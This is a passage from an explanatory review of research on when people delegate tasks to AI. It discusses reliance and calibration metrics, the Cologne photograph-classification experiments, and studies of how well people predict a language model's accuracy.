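Only four comparisons in the 2024 analysis involved work that researchers had divided in advance, and their average effect ($g = 0.22$) could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results by both standards when people and the AI had different sub-tasks or some other division of labor. This gives delegation some support, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

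The 2026 figures also depend on AI agents, which found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions and disagreed mainly where it could not get the full text.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, there is no way to tell whether the people added anything to what the AI would have done without them.

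### Keeping too much and delegating too much

A team's score doesn't show what went wrong. The delegator in the example lost 16 points compared with a perfect division, and sorting her mistakes by type is a first step towards explaining them.

She kept 15 items that she got wrong. The AI would have got 12 of these right, so she lost 12 points by not delegating them. She also delegated 20 items that she would have got right, and lost 4 points because the AI got 4 of them wrong.

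For advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn the same distinction into two rates. A participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance is

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{items on which she drops a wrong answer for right advice}}{\text{items on which she is wrong at first and the advice is right}},$$

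and relative self-reliance is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{items on which she keeps a right answer despite wrong advice}}{\text{items on which she is right at first and the advice is wrong}}.$$

Both rates leave out items on which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because her final answer then doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If researchers don't record her first answer, they could mistake agreement for good judgment.

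The two rates mean little separately. Someone who never changes her mind has an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of zero. Their sum matters because it exceeds 100% only when a person adopts right advice more often than wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy this is to miss. They asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. Participants who saw no explanations of the AI's advice had an RSR of 71.9% and an RAIR of 29.6%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But when the AI disagreed with them, these participants adopted wrong advice about as often as right advice (28.1% and 29.6% of the time). Participants who saw explanations adopted 38.9% of the right advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart.

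Changes that raise one rate can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but reduced RSR, so a study that reported only RAIR would have made the examples look purely helpful. A single combined score can also mislead, because it can rise simply when people follow a mostly accurate AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

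Researchers don't agree on what to call the same behavior. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reports that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one classification scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so two studies that both report over-reliance may have counted different things.

### Adapting the rates to delegation

Researchers can measure the quality of delegation by how many items went to the party that would have answered them correctly. In the example, only the AI would have been right on 24 items, and the delegator handed over 12 of them, or 50%. Only she would have been right on 14 items, and she kept 10 of them, or 71%. These rates measure how well she chose which items to delegate. In an advice experiment, where people accept or reject the AI's advice, the same rates measure how well they judge answers.

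These figures require the person's own answers to the items she delegated, which most delegation experiments don't collect. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, estate agents and finance professionals first decided which predictions to delegate, then made all of them themselves, including the delegated ones. Their own predictions for delegated cases did not count towards their bonus. If they took less care over those cases, they would make more mistakes, and their delegation would look better than it was.

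### Poor choices and missing knowledge

Delegating more would help the delegator only a little, even though sorting her mistakes by type seems to suggest it. If she delegated everything, she would no longer lose the 12 points from keeping items, but her losses from delegating would grow from 4 points to 14.

This is because she didn't know enough to do better. She felt sure about 65 items and unsure about 35. She was right on 77% of the first group and would have been right on 57% of the second, while the AI was right on 80% of each. With only that feeling to go on, she would have done best to delegate everything, which would have scored 80. Of the 16 points she lost, a poor choice accounts for 2 and a lack of knowledge for 14.

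She could recover the 2 lost points by learning how her accuracy compares with the AI's. To recover any of the 14 lost points, she would need a better sense of which answers she gets wrong, or some information about which items the AI gets wrong.

The idea of judging a person by the best score possible with her information comes from decision theory. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use it to study advice. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the item, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and chooses between the two answers. They then compare four scores:

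- $R_\varnothing$, the score of the better party alone;
- $R$, the rational decision-maker's score;
- $R^m$, her score if she has to adopt the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did when the two disagreed;
- $B$, the real person's score.

The most that combining the two answers can add is $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$. Guo and colleagues express two losses as shares of it:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

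The first is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it on the wrong items.

This split differs from the 2 and 14 points above. To apply it to the delegator, researchers would have to replace the AI's recommendation with the information she had, which was how sure she felt, and count all delegated items. The rational score is then 80. Someone who could delegate only 35 items would choose the 35 she felt unsure about, as the delegator did, and would score 78. So the delegator lost all 2 points by delegating too rarely, and none by picking the wrong items given how sure she felt. The 14 points appear in neither loss because they lie above the best score possible with her information. The shares can't be calculated here, since the AI alone also scores 80 and $\Delta$ is zero.

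Measuring the two losses separately can change what researchers recommend. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, which the original researchers had suspected was the problem, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

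The rational score is hard to estimate when every item is different. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by letting the decision-maker learn from the results she is scored on, so she in effect knows who will be right. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar items. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions. In the example, such an upper limit would be 94 instead of 80, and the delegator would seem to have failed to use information that she never had.

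### How often people delegate and how well they choose

Researchers often report the share of items that people delegate, but this says little about the quality of their choices. A simple check is to compare the team's score with what it would have been if the person had delegated the same number of items at random. If she delegates a share $d$ of the items, the gain from selection is

$$T - \big[(1-d)\,H + d\,A\big].$$

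The table applies this to five people who each face the 100 items from the example.

| What the person delegates | Score | Score with random choice | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items, all of which she would get wrong | 74 | 70.5 | 3.5 |
| The 35 items she is unsure about | 78 | 73.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 items chosen at random | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| All 100 items | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Exactly the 30 items she would get wrong | 94 | 73 | 21 |

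The first person makes no mistakes in choosing what to delegate, but she delegates so little that she scores lower than the third, who chooses blindly. Anyone comparing their scores would conclude that the third was the better delegator. If both could delegate 30 items, the first might do far better.

In the 2021 Cologne experiment with blurred photographs, people may have chosen well which items to delegate but delegated too few. They delegated only 7.6% of the items. Delegating that many at random would have raised their accuracy by less than half a point, yet they scored 3.1 points higher than people who could not delegate. However, the 3.1-point difference could be due to chance.

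This check suits delegation because it can be done without the person's answers to the items she delegated. However, it requires a good estimate of how she would have scored alone. When gains are small, an error of two or three points in that estimate can reverse the conclusion.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* includes another way to isolate selection. Each estate agent made three delegation decisions after seeing a description of the apartment and one before seeing it. When she decided before seeing the description, she had no information about the apartment to guide her choice. If a treatment makes people delegate more effectively only when they can see the description, it has probably improved their selection. If it helps equally in both cases, they may just have become better at the task.

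### Calibration error

The measures so far start from what people delegate. Psychologists start from how confident people are, which may explain why they delegate badly.

The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. *Knowing (Not) to Know* gives the example of an estate agent who expects 75% of her price predictions to be accurate but gets two out of four right, which makes her overconfident by 25 percentage points. With only four predictions, luck strongly affects the score. Someone who has a 50% chance of being right each time, and knows it, will still get at most one right 31% of the time and then look badly overconfident. Scores based on so few answers are useful for comparing the averages of large groups, but not for judging individuals.

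Overconfidence on some items can also cancel out underconfidence on others. To prevent this, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and add up the gaps without their signs:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert c_b - a_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $c_b$ is the average confidence in the group, and $a_b$ is the share of the group's answers that are right.

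Suppose the delegator in the example says she is 90% confident about each item she feels sure of and 40% confident about each of the others. Her average confidence is 72.5%, close to her accuracy of 70%, so she is well calibrated by the simple measure. But she is 13 points overconfident about the first group and 17 points underconfident about the second, which gives her a calibration error of 14.5 points.

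Poor calibration led her to keep the first group, where she rated her accuracy at 90%, above the AI's 80%. If she had known her true accuracy there was 77%, she would have delegated everything and gained the 2 points. She still could not have gained the other 14 points, because corrected ratings would put the same items in the same two groups.

Distrust of the AI could lead to the same choice, so researchers have to ask people about the AI's accuracy as well as their own.

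### Sensitivity

A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The delegator in the example was sure about 71% of the items she would get right and 50% of those she would get wrong. In 36% of the possible pairs, she was sure of the right answer and unsure of the wrong one, and in another 50% she felt the same about both. Her AUC is therefore 0.61. It stays the same if she lowers all her ratings by ten points.

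AUC depends on the task as well as the person. If half of the questions are trivial and the other half impossible, almost anyone can tell which ones they got right. This makes it hard to use AUC to compare people's self-knowledge across tasks. AUC can still predict how well people will delegate on a given task, because telling right answers from wrong ones is just as useful when it is easy.

Psychologists deal with this by using a measure called meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau recommend for comparing people whose performance differs. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item, such as X-rays with and without a tumor:

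$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A radiologist who detects 84% of tumors and raises a false alarm on 16% of healthy patients has a d′ of about 2. Her meta-d′ is worked out from her confidence ratings. It is the d′ that someone would need to produce ratings as informative as hers, if that person's confidence reflected all the evidence behind her answers. If the radiologist's meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio of the two is 0.6, and some of the evidence that guided her answers didn't reach her confidence.

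The ratio measures self-knowledge, but it can mislead an employer who wants to know whom to trust with delegation. Someone who does barely better than guessing can have a ratio of 1 while having almost no idea which of her answers are right. AUC is closer to what a delegator needs. The standard version of meta-d′ also assumes two possible answers, so it doesn't fit a task with ten, like the one in Cologne.

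Calibration error, AUC and meta-d′ suit delegation in one respect, because people can rate their confidence without seeing the AI's answer. But the timing of the rating matters, because someone who has worked through an item may know more about her chances of getting it right than someone who has to decide at a glance whether to delegate it.

None of the three measures accounts for the AI's mistakes. Suppose all 20 of the AI's mistakes in the example fell among the 30 items the person gets wrong. With an AUC of 1, she would delegate exactly those 30, the AI would get 10 of them right, and the two would score 80 together, the same as the AI alone.

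## Whether people delegate badly because they misjudge themselves

People may delegate badly because they don't know which answers they would get wrong, because they lack a good rule for deciding when to delegate, or because they prefer to do the work themselves. Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment to distinguish these explanations. They recruited 453 new participants on Mechanical Turk and gave them the same 100 photographs and the same AI, which was right on 77 of them. This time, participants also rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain).

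### Teaching and enforcing a rule

The baseline group of 150 people could delegate any photograph, as in 2018. Another 157 could do the same but were advised to delegate if their certainty was 1, 2 or 3 and to classify the photograph themselves if it was 4. The remaining 146 had no delegation button. They rated their certainty, and the software passed every photograph with a certainty below 4 to the AI.

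If people had not thought of a good rule, hearing one should have raised their scores. If they were reluctant to use the AI, enforcing the rule should have raised scores further. If scores stayed low even then, the likely cause was the certainty ratings.

| Group | Average accuracy | Median accuracy | Photographs delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.8% | 77.0% | 13.1% |
| Rule explained | 76.7% | 80.0% | 34.2% |
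| Rule enforced | 77.5% | 79.0% | 33.5% |

Both versions of the rule more than doubled delegation, but accuracy rose only slightly. The 2.7-point gain from enforcing the rule was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the 1.9-point gain from explaining it could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The baseline group again did significantly worse than the AI alone. The other two groups spent nearly an hour on the task and, on average, scored about the same as if they had delegated all 100 photographs to the AI.

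The enforced rule resembled the one the AI used to delegate to people in 2018, when the pairs scored 87.0%. Software applied the rule in both cases, so a poor strategy or a refusal to delegate cannot easily explain the 9.5-point gap.

### Certainty on easy and hard photographs

Fügener and colleagues then compared people's certainty with the difficulty of the photographs, again measured by the share of people working alone in 2018 who had classified each one correctly. On the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people got right, certainty fell steadily as difficulty rose. The line fitted to the baseline group's ratings gives an average certainty of 3.9 for a photograph that everyone got right and 2.8 for one that 70% got right.

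On the other 41 photographs, certainty hardly changed with difficulty. It averaged about 2.9 for photographs that 60% of people could classify and 2.8 for those that only 20% could. Delegation by people who knew the rule hardly changed either. It stayed between 50% and 60%, and the small rise with difficulty could be due to chance.

Yet in all three groups, the lower people's average certainty rating for a photograph, the more often they delegated it. Fügener and colleagues infer that people were acting sensibly on a faulty sense of difficulty. They attribute the poor results to a lack of metaknowledge, which they describe as an unconscious limitation, unlike a deliberate refusal to use algorithms.

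Psychologists have long found that people judge their own certainty worse on hard questions than on easy ones. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. This can happen even if people don't generally overrate themselves. Suppose someone gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but can't tell which are which, so she says she is 70% confident in each answer. If there are equally many of each, her average confidence matches her overall accuracy, but she is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

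### What people did know about their answers

The flat line for hard photographs shows averages across many people. It doesn't show how well each person's certainty distinguished her right answers from her wrong ones, which is what matters when she delegates.

Photographs can also be hard for different reasons. People probably realize they are guessing when the object is small or half hidden, but when two breeds of dog look alike, most people may choose the wrong one and feel sure of it. Averaging over both kinds of photograph could produce a flat line even if people judged their own accuracy well on the first kind.

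The baseline group's accuracy at each level of certainty is a more direct test. On the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time when their certainty was 1, 52% when it was 2, 68% when it was 3 and 87% when it was 4. They were about twice as likely to be right when most certain as when least certain. Some of this difference comes from the easy photographs, where certainty tracked difficulty, but that also helps people decide what to delegate. These figures exclude the photographs they delegated, on which they might have done worse.

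People therefore had some self-knowledge, though it was weak. Fügener and colleagues overstate the weakness when they write that people "are not able to differentiate" between what they can and can't do, although they add that this applies especially to difficult images.

### Photographs that are hard for both

When the rule used these ratings, they helped less than one might expect given how informative they were. One reason is that the AI seems to have struggled with many of the photographs that people handed over.

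A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the group with the enforced rule got 87% of their kept photographs right, as the baseline group did when they felt certain. They kept 66.5 photographs on average and delegated 33.5, for a total of 77.5 right. The AI's accuracy on the delegated photographs was then

$$\frac{77.5 - 0.87 \times 66.5}{33.5} \approx 0.59.$$

The AI was right on 77% of all the photographs but, by this estimate, on only 59% of the ones it received.

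The estimate is probably too low, because the 87% comes from a different group. People under the enforced rule rated the hard photographs at about 3.2 on average, compared with 2.8 in the other two groups. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some of them claimed to be certain to keep the software from taking photographs away. If so, they kept more photographs they got wrong. If they were right on 82% of the photographs they kept, the AI was right on about 69% of the rest, which is still below its average.

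A related result doesn't depend on the borrowed figure. The group scored half a point more than the AI alone, and the gain can only come from the photographs people kept, since the AI answered the others in either case. People kept the 66.5 photographs they felt certain about, so they were less than one percentage point more accurate than the AI on those. Most of their work therefore went into photographs that the AI would have classified equally well.

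The rule may have been partly at fault. Fügener and colleagues set the cut-off at 4 because they expected people to be right less than 77% of the time at lower levels of certainty. But 77% was the AI's average across all photographs, and the ideal rule compares people with the AI on the same photographs. When people's certainty was 3, they were right 68% of the time. The AI may have done no better on those photographs, in which case delegating them would not have improved accuracy.

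Shared difficulty limits how much any delegator can gain, even one with perfect metaknowledge. In 2018, the average person working alone got about 28 photographs wrong, and the AI would have got about 64% of those right. Delegating only those 28 would have raised the combined accuracy to about 90%, so shared difficulty alone can't explain an accuracy of 77.5%. The best support for the researchers' explanation is that the AI faced the same problem when it delegated, but its scores were a much better guide to its mistakes than people's certainty was to theirs.

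### Delegating too little

The baseline group delegated only 13% of the photographs, and half of its members delegated 8% or less. Yet people rated their certainty below 4 on at least a third of the photographs when the rule was enforced. The baseline group therefore kept many photographs they had doubts about.

These doubts lowered their accuracy only slightly. Enforcing the rule corrected most of the under-delegation and raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but the baseline group scored about 15 points below a perfect division of the work (using the 89.9% from 2018). Delegating too little therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the gap, though it was enough to make people less accurate than the AI alone.

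### A wish for control

Fügener and colleagues argue that people were not reluctant to use the AI, since they delegated far more after hearing the rule. But participants in an experiment may follow advice simply because the researchers gave it, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they would prefer on their own.

The inflated ratings under the enforced rule suggest that some people wanted to keep photographs, even though a right answer earned five cents whoever gave it. They may have enjoyed the task or disliked having no say. Wanting to keep photographs could help explain why the baseline group delegated so little, but it probably doesn't explain the low scores of people who used the rule. Those who only heard the rule had no reason to inflate their ratings, and on the hard photographs they didn't, yet they scored no better than those who had to follow it.

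### Low effort

The lowest scores in the three groups were 16%, 24% and 14%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. These participants were probably clicking without thinking, because if they had merely wanted to avoid work, they could have delegated everything and scored 77%.

Their scores pulled down the averages. The median participant who heard the rule scored 80%, three points above the AI alone, so a typical person did gain something from dividing the work, and carelessness may have hidden that gain in the averages. But carelessness can't explain the whole gap between people and the AI at delegating. The cutoff for even the top quarter of this group was 82.5%, while pairs in which the AI delegated averaged 87.0%.

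### Wrong beliefs about the AI

Participants knew only the AI's overall accuracy, so someone who found a photograph hard might reasonably assume that it was hard for the AI too. If she expected the AI to get only 60% of such photographs right, she would have little reason to delegate one that she had a 60% chance of getting right herself.

The calculation above suggests that this belief would have been partly correct. Fügener and colleagues did not ask people how well they expected the AI to do on each photograph, so their experiment can't distinguish people who misjudged themselves from people who misjudged the AI.

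### Feedback after every photograph

If people misjudge themselves because they never learn when they are wrong, feedback might help. In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues ran a third study with 289 people, who again saw 100 photographs and could press a button to delegate to the AI. After each photograph, about half of them were also shown their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer.

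The feedback made no detectable difference. Accuracy was 53.4% without it and 54.4% with it (p = 0.70), and people delegated 12.0% of the photographs without it and 12.4% with it (p = 0.86). In both groups, people's certainty tracked difficulty on the easy photographs but not on the hard ones. Feedback also had no significant benefit in the experiment in the 2019 version of the paper.

However, careless work during the pandemic also seems to have affected this study. Its scores were more than 20 percentage points below the 74.8% that the second study's baseline group scored. In each group, a quarter of the participants scored below about 37%, and at least half delegated no more than one photograph in 100. Participants rated their certainty on the hard photographs at about 3.2, higher than the second study's baseline group did, though they were right much less often.

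A lack of metaknowledge about single photographs can't explain this behavior. Participants with feedback could see that the AI scored higher than they did, and even someone with no idea which of her own answers were wrong could have gained more than 20 points by delegating every photograph. Most people either weren't paying attention or didn't want to delegate, so the study is poor evidence about whether feedback can improve the self-knowledge of people who are trying to delegate well.

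### General beliefs and single items

People may judge single cases partly by their general opinion of themselves. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) studied this with 240 Americans who had to decide whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw 12 cases, described by age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and could delegate any of them to an AI that was 77% accurate in testing.

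Before starting, participants rated how good they and the AI were at the task in general. Then, for each case, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to it and chose whether to delegate it. They received no feedback and never saw the AI's answers. Afterwards, they classified all 12 cases themselves, including the ones they had delegated. Some participants also received charts of how income varied with age, education and so on, others received charts of the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, and the rest received both or neither.

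People who rated themselves or the AI higher in general also tended to give higher ratings on single cases. Among people without charts, a general self-rating ten points higher went with a self-rating about 5.5 points higher on the average case. For ratings of the AI, the figure was 4.7 points. The charts did not significantly weaken this link for self-ratings, but having both kinds of chart reduced it to about one point for ratings of the AI.

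This link may be reasonable, because someone who is better at the task should rate herself higher on most cases. People did adjust their ratings from case to case. Their ratings of themselves varied by about 12 points around each person's average and their ratings of the AI by about 8, so they seem to have thought the AI performed more consistently than they did.

Spitzer and Holstein also report what they call "AI optimism". People without charts gave the AI a general rating of 65% but rated it at 75% on single cases, while their two ratings of themselves hardly differed. This comparison doesn't test either belief about the AI against its actual results. If the ratings can be read as expected accuracy, the 75% rating was not optimistic, because it was close to the AI's actual 77%, and the general rating was too low.

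Both ratings affected delegation. People were more likely to keep a case when they rated themselves above their general level, and more likely to delegate it when they rated the AI above its general level. Without charts, the rating of oneself had the larger effect, which agrees with the view that people decide mainly by asking whether they are good enough for the item. (The study of belief updating described earlier found the opposite for advice.)

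Acting on these ratings did not help. When people rated themselves above their general level on a case, the combined answer was slightly less likely to be right, even after adjusting for differences between people and between cases. Spitzer and Holstein take this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation might be that the AI was better than people on most cases, so anything that led someone to keep a case would tend to lower the score. The charts made people act more strongly on their ratings but did not significantly improve the results.

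The study was exploratory, used one task and had each person make only 12 decisions. It suggests that extra information can change how often people delegate without improving what they choose to delegate, much as the rule did in Cologne.

### People who overestimate themselves

People often take poor metaknowledge to mean overconfidence. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether overconfident people make too little use of AI. Its 249 participants answered logic questions, each with four possible answers. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions, and then gave a final answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

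People who had overestimated their score followed the AI in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were exact and 50% for those who had underestimated. Their final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for people with exact estimates and 72% for underestimators. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own ability leads people to rely too little on AI.

This is hard to establish because of how people were grouped. Suppose everyone expects to get four of the six questions right. Those who get two right then count as overestimators and those who get six right count as underestimators, even though they all think equally well of themselves. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from the grouping itself. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because someone who ignores mostly good advice will tend to score lower and is then more likely to count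 as an overestimator.

Other results from the same experiment also suggest this. The overestimators were less likely than the underestimators to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong (27% against 67%), although overconfidence should make people stick to their own answers. Among the participants who answered a second set of six questions after a short tutorial, the former underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and the former overestimators' rose from 46% to 51%. The tutorial may have caused some of this, but the two groups would also have moved closer together if luck had helped to separate them initially.

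The experiment also tested reliance on advice, and a delegator probably depends even more on her opinion of herself.

### Judging oneself while using AI

Using AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people had similar results. The AI was ChatGPT, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

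On this kind of test, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people used AI. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate in estimating their own performance.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, suggests a reason. People normally judge their ability partly by the quality of their work, since a beginner's essay usually reads like a beginner's. With an AI's help, a beginner can produce an essay that looks like an expert's, so its quality is a weaker sign of the beginner's own ability.

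These participants estimated their score *with* the AI, whereas someone deciding whether to delegate has to know how well she would do without it. After using an AI for months, she might confuse the two and keep items she can no longer do alone, but Fernandes and colleagues did not test this.

Not everyone overestimates themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final six-question test. Every group's predictions were too low on average, by between half a question and one question. The study also measured how well participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for those who had used an AI assistant with no added feedback or rewards. These figures leave out the many people who got every question right or every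 question wrong, and with only about six questions each, individual scores are very imprecise. But the averages were clearly above the 0.5 expected from chance, so these participants, like those in Cologne, knew something about which of their answers were right.

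## Whether people can predict which tasks a language model will get right

A person who is unsure which of her own answers are wrong could still delegate well if she knew where the AI is reliable. Participants in Cologne knew the AI's overall accuracy on the set of photographs. A language model's accuracy can't be summed up in one figure, because the same model may draft contracts, solve equations and plan holidays, each with a different accuracy. Its users have to predict how well it will answer a new question from the answers they have already seen.

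### What people infer from one answer

Let $b(x)$ be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer question $x$ correctly, and let $b(x \mid x')$ be her belief after seeing its answer to another question, $x'$. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how she gets from the first belief to the second. If the model gets a college physics question right, she may become surer that it can do elementary mathematics, but she will probably infer nothing about Japanese literature.

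Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to measure how people revise their predictions about a language model. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then estimated again for the original question. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

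For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses and then mostly showed later participants the pairs it picked out. By the end, BERT could predict fairly well from the text of two questions whether people would change their minds, with an AUC of 0.81. A prediction that used only whether the model's answer had been right scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that designers could learn. Supporters of human-to-AI delegation need such a pattern to build AI for the items people will hand over.

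Mistakes seem to affect people's beliefs about a language model more than right answers do. Vafa and colleagues used a fitted BERT model to predict how people would respond to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance that the language model's answer to one question would change a person's estimate for the other was 0.46 if the answer was wrong and 0.32 if it was right. These figures are predictions, but they match a pattern in the survey responses. Difficulty also mattered in some examples, such as one where a right answer to a simple question about colors would hardly affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would.

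People predicted other people's performance more accurately than that of language models. In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, participants saw answers from both people and language models without knowing which were which. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. Their confidence was less clearly related to how the language models did. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this comparison is tentative.

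### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a better model does worse because people choose its questions. A basic model can do only arithmetic. An advanced model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The advanced model is at least as good as the basic one on every question.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. She tries the basic model, realizes it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only the ten arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. When she tries the advanced model, it solves a multivariable problem, so she assumes it can do any mathematics and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right, or 67%. Vafa and colleagues measure accuracy on the questions that people delegate, so the advanced model scores worse.

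This leaves out the questions the user answers herself. If she gets 80% of the calculus questions right, she and the basic model together answer 26 of the 30 correctly, compared with 20 when she gives everything to the advanced model. If she gets only 30% of them right, she and the basic model answer 16 correctly, so the advanced model is the better choice despite her mistake. Switching to the advanced model lowers the score only if she would have got more than half of the calculus questions right herself. If she knew that the advanced model was weak on single-variable questions and could do 80% of them herself, she and the advanced model would together answer 28 correctly.

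Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets at least one question right. They prove this by imagining a user who gives the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. The proof doesn't show how often real users would choose so badly.

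### Eight models compared

To find out how well people's beliefs fit real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be a person's belief that it will. The score over many questions is

$$\frac{\sum \big[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\big]}{\sum \big[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\big]}.$$

The score is high if people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the failures count. A person with weight $\alpha$ should delegate only if she thinks the model's chance of success is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for a weight of 1 and 99% for a weight of 99.

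| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which does the most harm when mistakes are serious.

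The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At 99%, all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other, and the researchers estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could be due to chance. The score at 99% also depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would have given the model roughly a 62% chance on those questions. Someone who delegates only when she is 99% sure would not delegate a question at 62%, so the score penalizes beliefs that would have done no harm.

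GPT-4 may also have scored low simply because it gets more questions right. A person who tries it is more likely to see a right answer, which makes her more confident that it will answer every related question correctly, including the ones it will get wrong. The test also relied on estimates of what people would have believed about each model, which Vafa and colleagues made using BERT and the survey averages. All eight models are now several generations old, so the ranking is of historical interest, but researchers could apply the method to any new model.

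### Judging an AI as if it were a person

People may mispredict which tasks an AI will get right because they judge it by what a person would find easy or hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. The habit works well for judging people. Suppose strong students get 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 70% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should lower his estimate that she is strong to 14% if she fails an easy problem, but only to 33% if she fails a hard one. If an AI fails easy and hard problems equally often, the two mistakes are equally informative, and the teacher would be wrong to treat failing the easy problem as stronger evidence of weakness.

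In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems, whether people found them easy or hard.

The researchers then asked 1,133 people to predict who would solve particular problems. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate for another person by 6.5 points and their estimate for ChatGPT by 3.2. Ideal forecasts would have fallen by about ten points for a person and hardly at all for ChatGPT. Participants recognized that a problem's difficulty for people matters less for an AI, but they still gave it far too much weight when judging ChatGPT. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when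 it failed a hard one.

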